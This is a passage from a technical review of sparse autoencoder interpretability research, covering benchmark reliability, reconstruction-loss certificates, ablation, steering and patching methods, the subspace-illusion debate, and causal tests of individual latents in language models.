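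Several of SAEBench's tests cover only a few labelled concepts, and a later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), undermines part of the evidence. The audit tested six of SAEBench's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The two tests based on ablation and classifiers did badly. When they ablated 500 latents, both gave an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. On synthetic data, one of them ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. The newer probing test was the most reliable.

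The Matryoshka result still partly holds up, because it also rests on absorption, which the audit left out, and on causal editing and probing. But Chanin found that most measures could not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. In a comparison of four Matryoshka variants, each trained three times, only seven of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance, and four of those seven were reconstruction scores.

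Reconstruction remains the default target partly because mean squared error barely fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, so researchers can see small improvements. But as Chanin points out, an arbitrary function of the latents could be just as repeatable.

### A certificate for the whole reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use spliced reconstructions to prove a bound on the original model's loss. Anyone can measure that loss directly, and more tightly. The reason for taking the detour is that the bound is informative only if the reconstruction preserves enough of the model's behaviour. They write it as

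R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε_loss + Δη

R(M) is the model's expected loss on new text, and the right-hand side has three terms.

- Proxy risk, R(h), is the loss of the spliced model when it may use only latents that appeared in an earlier calibration set.
- The reconstruction loss gap, ε_loss, is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the spliced one, this time with all latents allowed.
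- Support mismatch, η, is the probability that a new input needs a latent the calibration set never used. Its multiplier Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, because in those cases the bound assumes the worst.

Further terms account for the limited size of the test sample and shrink as the sample grows. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the certificate non-vacuous when the total is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B. This table gives their measurements for SAEs at five of the model's 32 layers, in bits and without the sample-size terms. The last column is how often the spliced model's most likely next token matched the original's.

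| Layer | Proxy risk | Loss gap | Mismatch term | Total | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.15 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.88 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.34 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 0.21 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

No amount of test data could certify layer 4 or layer 16, while layer 30 passes easily. This is partly because an error at an early layer has more computation left to disturb. But when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and spliced models just one or two layers after the splice, the models spliced at late layers were already closer to the original. Their errors then grew little, while errors from splices at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers. The layers differed much less in GPT-2 small, so depth does not determine the result for every model and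 SAE.

The Llama figures may also understate how well the dictionaries perform. Those SAEs were trained to use 192 latents per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 to compare models on equal terms. With 128 latents, layer 30 needed about 1,000 test sequences to pass instead of about 5,000.

The pass mark, however, is very lenient. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits, and the proxy risk is roughly that plus the loss gap, so the bound counts the damage from reconstruction twice. Ignoring mismatch, an SAE can pass with enough data if it adds less than about 5.8 bits to the loss. Layer 20 meets this condition even though the spliced model agrees with the original on the top token barely a third of the time. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, Llama's accuracy fell from 63% to 44% with the layer 20 reconstruction and to 58% with the layer 30 reconstruction.

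Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that the certificate concerns predictive behaviour, not the meaning or causal role of any individual latent. The loss gap depends only on x̂, so two dictionaries that produce the same x̂ have the same gap, even if they divide x̂ among their latents differently. In one experiment, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept every active value but reassigned the values to randomly chosen latents, and reconstruction became much worse. This shows that the pairing of values with decoder directions matters, but they note that it would matter just as much in a dictionary whose latents were uninterpretable.

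### Training on the model's output

If variance is the wrong target, SAEs can be trained on a better one. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained end-to-end SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's output and its output with x̂ spliced in, plus a sparsity penalty. In the example with u and v, reconstructing u would not reduce this loss, so such an SAE would use its latents for v. End-to-end SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary SAEs, with fewer latents active at a time and fewer in total, and their latents were about as interpretable.

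This method takes more compute to train because each step runs the rest of the model forwards and sends gradients back through it. An ordinary SAE can learn from stored activations without running the model.

A subtler drawback is that x̂ no longer has to resemble x. Training may find an activation that leads later layers to the right output through computations the original model doesn't perform, and the latents would then describe those computations instead. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues also trained a version that has to match the original activations at later layers. Gemma Scope 2 takes a milder approach, keeping the ordinary loss and adding an output term late in training, so x̂ still has to resemble x at the same layer.

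Output training can also improve individual latents. In the earlier example where the output was 3a, the ordinary loss was the same for a latent that fired on a and one that fired on its near-copy b. The output loss is higher for the latent that fires on b, because it gives the wrong output on the 2% of inputs where a and b differ. But this difference in loss is small, and a sparsity penalty or a competing latent could outweigh it. If a and b never differed in the training text, there would be no difference in loss, and the SAE could learn either latent.

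## How to test whether the model uses a feature

To find out whether a model uses a latent, researchers change that latent's contribution to the activation, leave the rest of the activation alone, and run the later layers again. Nearly every such test replaces the latent's value z_i with some other value v:

x′ = x + (v − z_i) d_i

Here x is the original activation and d_i is the latent's decoder direction. Ablation removes the latent's value or replaces it with a neutral one, steering usually raises it, and patching copies it from another input.

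### Ablating one latent

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and record x.
2. Encode x to get z_i.
3. Subtract z_i d_i from x.
4. Run the remaining layers on the result.
5. Compare the new output with the original one.

The comparison needs a metric m. A common choice is the difference in log probability between two answers, such as "is" and "are" after "The teacher", an example from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The effect of the ablation is then

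Effect = m(x − z_i d_i) − m(x)

Because the subtraction starts from x rather than the reconstruction x̂, it leaves the SAE's error ε unchanged. In the earlier toy example with encoder A, the activation is (1, 2), and latent 3 has a value of 2.2 and a decoder direction of (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the later layers compute m = x₁ + 0.5x₂, the log odds of one answer over another. Before ablation, m is 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favour. Subtracting latent 3's contribution, (1.32, 1.76), leaves (−0.32, 0.24), so m falls to −0.2, an effect of −2.2, and the odds become about 1.2 to 1 against.

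If we discarded the error, the later layers would receive (0, 0) and m would be 0. The effect would appear to be −2.0, because the error contributes −0.2. In a real model, the error often contributes far more than a single latent, so discarding it could hide the latent's effect.

When a latent fires on several tokens, the analyst also has to choose which of them to subtract it from. Attention can read the same information from any of those tokens, so ablating the latent at only one may change little.

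### Zero, mean and resampled values

Zero is only one possible replacement value. The alternatives are easy to compare in the toy example because each unit of latent 3 adds 1 to m.

| New value v | Effect on m | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.2 | What the latent contributes compared with being silent |
| Its mean, say 0.3 | −1.9 | What its value here contributes beyond its average |
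| Its value on another input, say 2.0 | −0.2 | How much of the difference between the two inputs it carries |

Setting a sparse latent to zero gives it the value it already has on most tokens, but a latent that fires almost everywhere is rarely zero. Replacing a sparse latent with its mean can give it a value it never takes. For example, a latent that is 10 on 3% of tokens and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.3. Resampling replaces the latent's value with its value on another input, so the value is always real, but the result depends on the other input. If both inputs mention a teacher, swapping the value of a "teacher" latent changes nothing, even if the model relies on it.

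Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, point out that the choice of the second input largely defines the task. They also compared different replacement values when searching for circuits. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with values from a matched second input had an average distance of 0.03 from the full model's behaviour, compared with 0.29 for circuits found with means and 0.75 for random circuits. They expected this result, partly because the evaluation itself used values from matched inputs.

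### Steering and patching

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the decoder direction, whatever the encoder reads:

x′ = x + α d_i

Encoder A leaves latent 3 inactive on a token with activation (−1, 0.5), where m is −0.75. Adding 2.2 times the decoder direction gives (0.32, 2.26) and raises m to 1.45, which reverses the preferred answer. Because steering bypasses the encoder, this doesn't show that the latent fires at the right times, or that the model ever makes such a change by itself. An α within the latent's normal range is therefore more informative than a much larger one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

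Patching takes the new value from a second input. To test a latent for plural subjects, we encode "The teachers", record the latent's value, and write it into a run on "The teacher":

x′ = x_base + (z_source − z_base) d_i

If the latent's activation is 2.2 on the source and 0 on the base, the arithmetic is the same as in the steering example. Patching also uses the same formula as resampled ablation, but the prediction is stricter, because the model should switch to "are" rather than just become less sure of "is". Since the patched value is the encoder's output on a real input, patching tests the encoder and decoder together.

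### Estimating ablations from a gradient

Ablating 65,000 latents one at a time takes 65,000 partial runs for every prompt. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a straight-line estimate:

Estimated effect = (v − z_i) × (∇m · d_i)

The gradient ∇m gives the slope of m with respect to each entry of the activation, and one backward pass computes it for all latents. In the toy example, the estimate is exact because m is linear.

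Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a latent z is 2.2 and the output is min(z, 1), which stops rising once z reaches 1. The slope at 2.2 is zero, so the estimate is too, but ablation lowers the output by 1. If the output is instead max(0, z − 2), the estimate is −2.2 and the true effect is only −0.2. Integrated gradients reduce both errors by averaging the slope at several points between the old and new values. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, the estimates become −1.1 and 0.

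Marks and colleagues found that the plain gradient accurately estimated the effects of most latents and error terms, but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients helped considerably. A sensible procedure is to shortlist latents by gradient and then ablate each one to measure its effect. But even exact ablation tests only one component at a time. In Mueller and colleagues' tests on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, exact patching of individual connections did worse than the gradient estimate (a distance of 0.49 against 0.15, where lower is better). They ran exact patching, the slower method, on fewer examples, but they also point out that individual effects may not predict what happens when many components change together.

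### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A large effect can have dull explanations, and each of the three claims needs its own control.

| Claim | Test | Control | What the control rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the latent where it fires; the behaviour should weaken | Ablate other latents with similar firing rates and strengths | Removing any equally active latent does as much damage |
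| Sufficiency | Switch the latent on where it is silent; the behaviour should appear | Add random directions of equal length | Any push of that size has the same result |
| Specificity | Repeat both tests | Measure unrelated tasks as well | The latent affects everything the model does |

Firing rate matters because a latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens has many more chances to change an average than one that fires on a thousandth. Random directions are also useful controls for ablation, as in *Amnesic Probing*, but a single one is a weak control because in thousands of dimensions it will mostly miss whatever the later layers respond to. Another latent's decoder direction, scaled to the same length, is a stronger control.

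A latent can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, and vice versa. If either of two latents can trigger a refusal, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the refusal requires both, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

For a set of latents C, Marks and colleagues test sufficiency by setting everything outside C to its mean and computing

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

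M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every latent and error term set to its mean. If m is 3 for the set C, 4 for M and 1 for ∅, then C recovers (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or two thirds, of the behaviour. If C is complete, the same score for everything outside C should be near zero. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M, about 100 nodes recovered most of the behaviour, but those nodes could include whole SAE error terms. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model, so the latents alone were not sufficient.

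### Backups and unnatural activations

The backups described earlier are always active, but others become active only when another part of the model fails. To catch these, researchers can measure the effect on the layers just after the edit, before a backup can compensate.

A test can also show an effect that the edit itself creates, because the edited activation may be one the model would never produce. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate value occurs naturally. They found that three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, moved activations away from their natural distribution. Keeping the SAE's error term avoids the shift from reconstruction,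 but not the shift from changing a latent.

Such shifts don't undermine most claims if they have no effect on the later layers. They are a problem when they activate a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs, because the model can then produce the predicted answer through that pathway instead of the one being tested.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number x, stores h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

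Now suppose we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, copying from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected first unit and adds half of it to the dormant second unit.

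They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the test sentences, Mary and John are introduced, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Patching along a direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore lowered the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

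In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Their best point is that the check also rejects the correct direction in the toy network. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), lies partly in the space that the output weights ignore. Without that part, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect. They also note that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their metric by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

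The reply shows that a patch is not necessarily an illusion just because it stops working when the ignored part of its direction is removed. It does not refute the comparison with the whole layer. The two sides also agree on where GPT-2 small represents the position of the names. Wu and colleagues got an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) generalises that comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. By this rule, if patching the MLP direction has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole layer has an effect of −8%, the rest of the layer contributes about −55%. Training for the largest effect favours directions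 whose effect exceeds that of the whole. When they instead trained DAS to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside that of any learned part.

An ordinary SAE latent is less prone to this problem, because SAE training doesn't reward effects on the model's output, and a direction along which activations never vary doesn't help reconstruct them. But picking the latent with the largest effect out of 65,000 reintroduces some selection for effects on the output.

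Researchers don't yet know how often interventions succeed through abnormal pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and tried to detect patches that worked through them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of how unusual the patched activation looked did worse than guessing. A better test forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and measured how much of the decision disappeared. It worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one agreement task, but DAS was not allowed to use the genuine direction in that test.

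### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Benchmarks apply these methods to whole dictionaries. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares learned dictionaries with one built from labels. For the sentences about Mary and John, the labels are the two names and their order. The vector for "the right answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts. Adding a prompt's three vectors, one for each label, to the overall average gives a reconstruction of its activation.

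The sufficiency test replaces activations with their reconstructions. The necessity test replaces them with the average activation plus the SAE's reconstruction error, which keeps shared information such as grammar but removes what the dictionary captured. A third test edits a single attribute, for instance by removing one latent and adding another, and counts how often the model then predicts the same token as it would with the real activation from the altered prompt. This test also measures how much of the reconstruction the edit removed, because otherwise a dictionary with one latent for every full combination of names and order would pass by overwriting everything.

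Plain L1-trained SAEs did well on sufficiency and necessity when trained on the task's own prompts, but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the procedure could choose any latents rather than only those whose firing best matched the label. SAEs trained on general web text did worse. The method only works for tasks that researchers already understand well enough to label.

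### RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the causal editing test in SAEBench. If we patch the "continent" latents from Tokyo into Paris, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The score averages the share of target answers that change to the source's value (Cause) and the share of other answers that stay the same (Isolation).

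On Llama 2 7B, with entities held out from training, SAE latents scored 48.6%, a learned selection of plain activation entries scored 52.2%, and a version of DAS trained on both goals scored 60.1%. The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues used a classifier to choose latents by how well they predict, but chose the plain entries by their effect under intervention. Their SAE edits also left out the reconstruction error. Instead of using a classifier, Karvonen and colleagues train a mask to select which latents to swap.

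Mueller and colleagues made the selection fair by training the same kind of mask on SAE latents and on plain entries, which they call neurons. Their benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. In the second, researchers write down a small program that the model might be following. For two-digit addition, one variable is the carried 1. If the model is adding 17 + 25 and we patch in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the program's answer becomes 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such cases in which the model's answer matches the program's. These are the average percentages across layers for Gemma 2 2B:

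| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Position of that answer | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Language of a city | 62 | 54 | 53 | 45 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

At the best single layer, SAE latents scored one point higher than neurons for continent and language but nine points lower for country. Overall, they were no better than neurons as units for these variables. The model may still use the latents, since it may compute with variables nobody tested. Every method scored at chance on addition in Gemma, so Gemma may have no carry variable to find.

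DAS has the advantage of training on the variable itself, and its lead calls for some caution given Tanyel and Ayvaz's results. Later gains call for caution too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a follow-up competition, reports substantial improvements from methods that transform activations non-linearly. But Liu and Chen note that earlier work showed a flexible enough transformation can align any network with any algorithm, so a higher score may reflect the transformation more than the model.

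## What causal tests of individual features have found

The benchmarks above score a dictionary on a few variables that researchers chose in advance. Other studies start from individual latents that already have a name or a geometric match, and test whether they behave as that name or match suggests. Menon and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on transformers that had learned formal languages, such as strings of balanced brackets, and found that latents correlated with features of the input did not always affect the model's computation.

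### Latents that match a feature but never fire on it

In a toy network, researchers can compare latents with the true features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The trained network kept the 22 most important features and dropped the rest. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the network's activations, each with 128 latents. The good one had four latents active at a time, and the deliberately poor one had 13.

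For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. By a common standard, an SAE has recovered a feature if this similarity is at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature on its own 500 times and checked whether its matched latent ever fired.

In the first run, 17 of the 22 matched latents in the poor SAE never fired, compared with two of 22 in the good one. The abstract describes the 17 as features that passed the 0.90 standard, but the detailed results don't support this. Bal reports only one of the 17 above 0.90, and with these settings an average of just 11% of features reached that level. Most of the 17 were poor matches to begin with. A second run, which fixed every source of randomness, counted only the features that passed:

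| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features matched at 0.90 or above | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched latents that never fire | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 134 | 68 |

Specificity is the drop in the target feature's output divided by the average change in the other features' outputs, so a value of 1 would mean that the ablation affected its target no more than it affected the others on average. The poor SAE matched about 11% of features in one run and 82% in another with the same settings, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

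All five silent latents in the second run are silent for the same reason. The toy network stores some pairs of features, called antipodal pairs, in opposite directions along a single line. Suppose the first feature's direction is a unit vector w, the second's is −w, and a latent uses w as both its encoder row and its decoder direction. If the first feature is present with strength 2, the activation is 2w, the encoder computes 2 and the latent fires. If the second is present with strength 2, the activation is −2w and the encoder computes −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The cosine similarity between the decoder direction and the second feature is −1, which counts as a perfect match when we ignore the sign.

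Bal calls a latent read-inert for a feature if the encoder never activates it when the feature is present, so a monitor that relies on that latent would miss the feature. A latent is write-inert if pushing the activation along its decoder direction does not change the feature. The antipodal latents are read-inert but not write-inert, because subtracting w moves the activation towards the second feature. All five antipodal latents steered their features well. For one of them, in the good SAE, subtracting w raised the target feature's output 310 times as much as it changed the average other feature. Bal found no latent that detected its feature but failed to steer it.

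These five cases are mainly evidence against ignoring the sign. A matching rule that required a positive cosine would never have paired those latents with those features. Bal attributes most of the 17 silent latents in the first run to the other cause, which is harder to detect from the decoder. In a TopK SAE, a latent can point in the right direction and still stay silent because k other latents have larger values.

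Bal presents the toy numbers as a calibration for the easy case. Bal also ran a small census on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, covering 83 concepts such as beekeeping and law. Each concept's direction was the difference between the average activation on eight prompts about the concept and the average on eight other prompts. Only seven directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more with any latent, and one of the seven matched latents never fired on its concept. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such silent matches runs from 0.4% to 58%. Bal recorded activations only at each prompt's final token, so a latent that fired only earlier in the prompt would count as silent.

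### "Reasoning" latents that respond to single words

Researchers have no list of true features, so they often find latents by comparing two sets of text. To find latents for reasoning, they might compare step-by-step solutions with ordinary prose and keep the latents that fire much more strongly on the solutions. But the solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent for one of those words could be selected too.

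Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested this by putting the words into text that contains no reasoning:

1. Select the 100 latents that best separate reasoning text from other text.
2. For each latent, find the tokens and short phrases in the reasoning text on which it fires most strongly.
3. Insert a few of them into non-reasoning passages, for example three tokens at the start or scattered through the passage.
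4. Compare the latent's activation with and without the insertion.

They measured the change as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. A latent counts as token-driven if d is at least 0.8, and as context-dependent if d is below 0.2 or the change isn't statistically significant. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few tokens activated 45–90% of the selected latents.

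A language model wrote counterexamples for the context-dependent latents that were analysed further. Some were non-reasoning passages that activated a latent, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but no longer activated it. No latent met all the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours word detectors. In their simplified model, an activation contains a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", plus a varied part spread over many directions. With an L1 penalty of weight λ and orthogonal decoder directions, the best code shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller ones to zero. If the cue has length 1, the varied part has a typical length of 1, and λ is 0.4, the cue's coefficient drops from 1 to 0.8. When the varied part spreads over 100 directions, its coefficients are typically about 0.1, and fewer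 than 5% exceed the cutoff of 0.2. With 400 directions, almost none do. The derivation assumes a fixed, ideal dictionary, so it explains how the bias could arise but does not show that real SAEs have it.

To get the 45–90% figure, Ma and colleagues classified each latent by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting tokens, which tends to raise the rate. More importantly, the test changes the text and measures the latent's firing, so it tests only the encoder. A latent that fires on "wait" might still help the model go back and check its work. They also steered with the top-ranked latents and saw little change on reasoning benchmarks, but this was a small supplementary study.

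### Removing latents for single tokens

Labels for single-token latents are easier to check because they imply a precise prediction. If a latent stands for "Manhattan", removing it should lower the logit of "Manhattan", which is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 3.9 million latents in six models and selected for ablation about 26,600 whose decoder direction pointed clearly towards one token's input vector. They subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it fired and compared the effect with that of removing other latents of similar strength.

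In 178 of 208 combinations of model, layer and SAE family, removing single-token latents lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than removing the controls. This is good evidence that such latents have effects, but it counts combinations rather than individual latents, and a combination can pass with tiny effects. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope dictionaries, the median logit change was −0.0024, which lowers the token's odds by about 0.2% if the other logits stay the same. Across all models, 58% of latents for numbers changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 13% of latents for content nouns, the largest category.

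The effects also depended on depth. With the same dictionaries, the average change went from −0.02 in the first quarter of Gemma 2 2B's layers to −0.26 in the last quarter. Removing early latents caused more disruption in the layers that followed.

Part of the effect may come from how Cho and colleagues chose the latents, because subtracting a direction that points towards a token's vector could lower that token's logit whatever the latent's role. They checked this by comparing single-token latents with the most similarly aligned alternatives they could find, and the single-token latents had significantly larger effects in eight of nine cases. But few alternatives were as well aligned. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, the alternatives were much less well aligned and still lowered the logit by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for the single-token latents.

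Cho and colleagues also measured a narrow output, the logit of the latent's own token at the positions where the latent fired. A latent that fires on "New" may matter mainly because it helps the model predict "York", and this test would miss that effect.

### The same token in different dictionaries

Cho and colleagues conclude that a latent's causal role depends on which family of SAEs it comes from. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to rank candidates for the next token. They count a token as recovered if its average rank after the ablation is no worse than about twice its rank before, so a token that falls from 40th to 70th place has recovered, but one that falls to 90th has not. With LlamaScope, a family of TopK dictionaries that they tested on Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, 96–98% of tokens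 recovered. The share was 62–71% in four of the five Gemma configurations and 91% in the fifth.

Cho and colleagues take LlamaScope's high recovery rate to mean that its latents are redundant, with other latents making up for the missing one. The rate probably doesn't show this, because they measured it at the same layer as the ablation, before any later layer could compensate. A high rate means only that the token's rank at that layer hardly changed. At the model's output, ablation lowered the logit by a median of 0.37 in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest median effect among the seven configurations that covered all or nearly all layers. Cho and colleagues also ran LlamaScope only on the Llama and DeepSeek models and the other dictionary families only on Gemma and GPT-2, although the paper's abstract presents the contrast as one between dictionaries for the same base model.

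A fairer comparison uses two Gemma models that have both Gemma Scope and BatchTopK dictionaries. It covers 627 pairs of latents, one from each type of dictionary, that stood for the same token at the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope, and disrupted later layers nearly twice as much. Recovery rates were almost the same, at 68% and 66%. Individual pairs could differ greatly. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

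The two families differ in dictionary size and training as well as in how they enforce sparsity, so the cause is unclear. The number of active latents probably contributes. In TopK dictionaries for layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, cutting that number from 100 to 25 strengthened the average ablation effect from −0.036 to −0.152. JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend. The model was the same each time, so the size of an ablation effect partly reflects how the dictionary divides up the activation.

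### Effects that change with the context

A fixed target token works badly for latents that support an operation such as copying. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues studied three SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They call a latent pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, and value-like if it carries fixed information, such as the country a city is in.

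The search for pointer-like latents used tasks such as copying the word that had followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt, or completing an invented rule like "every storpist is a stopin". Latents qualified if they fired on at least 90% of the examples the model got right. In one task, the model had to output the label that the prompt had assigned to a set of words. Removing nine TopK latents together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. The effect was much weaker in some other cases. On the copying task, removing five latents from the ReLU SAE lowered accuracy only to 96%, compared with 98% for the controls. Because the latents were removed in sets, these results don't show that any single latent is necessary.

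They then removed latents one at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in every token's logit. If a latent always pushes the output the same way, its vectors of logit changes should point in roughly the same direction across contexts. This happened in only three of 239 cases for pointer-like latents and 25 of 10,632 for value-like ones.

A latent that helps copy many words should have only a small average effect on any one word's logit. Suppose a latent helps copy 100 words equally often, and removing it subtracts 2 from the logit of whichever word the model should copy. Removing it would change the logit of one of those words, such as "apple", by only −0.02 on average, although the latent matters in every prompt. A test that measured just one word's logit would make this latent look almost inert.

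The value-like result is more surprising because a latent for France might seem to need only one output direction. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing it can favour another country in one prompt and another language in the next. Depending on the SAE, about 14–36% of the value-like latents with enough data had effects that varied in only a few directions. More than half fitted none of the patterns the analysis could detect. All the results come from one layer of one small model.

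### Input latents, output latents and steering

Bal's toy model produced latents that could steer but not detect. The opposite problem is familiar in language models, where some latents detect but do not steer. In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished input latents, which mainly track patterns in the model's input, from output latents, which have an understandable effect on its output. Most labels describe only what a latent responds to, so they are a poor guide to steering.

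Arad and colleagues' output score tests the other side. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, explain how it works. The logit lens first picks a set of tokens M that represents the latent. The score is then the change in the following quantity when we amplify the latent:

P(M) = (1 − best rank in M / vocabulary size) × highest probability in M

If amplifying the latent raises the best token in M from a negligible probability to 0.3 and makes it the model's top prediction, the score is about 0.3. The model may still use a latent with a low score, because an input latent may feed an intermediate step, like the latents for increasing sequences in Pythia 70M.

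Wang and colleagues tested whether dictionaries with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents, and a language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

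The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents, and was not statistically significant at any level from 80 active latents upwards. These figures compare whole dictionaries, so we can't infer from them whether, within one dictionary, a latent with an accurate description steers better than one with a poor description.

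Choosing the right latents made more difference. Without selection, the average steering score was 0.13–0.17 out of 2, depending on the model. Selecting by output score raised it to 0.23–0.29. Wang and colleagues' criterion, which measures how much amplifying a latent changes the probability of the most likely next token, raised it to 0.29–0.40. After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. However, Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so part of the gain may come from selecting on the outcome.

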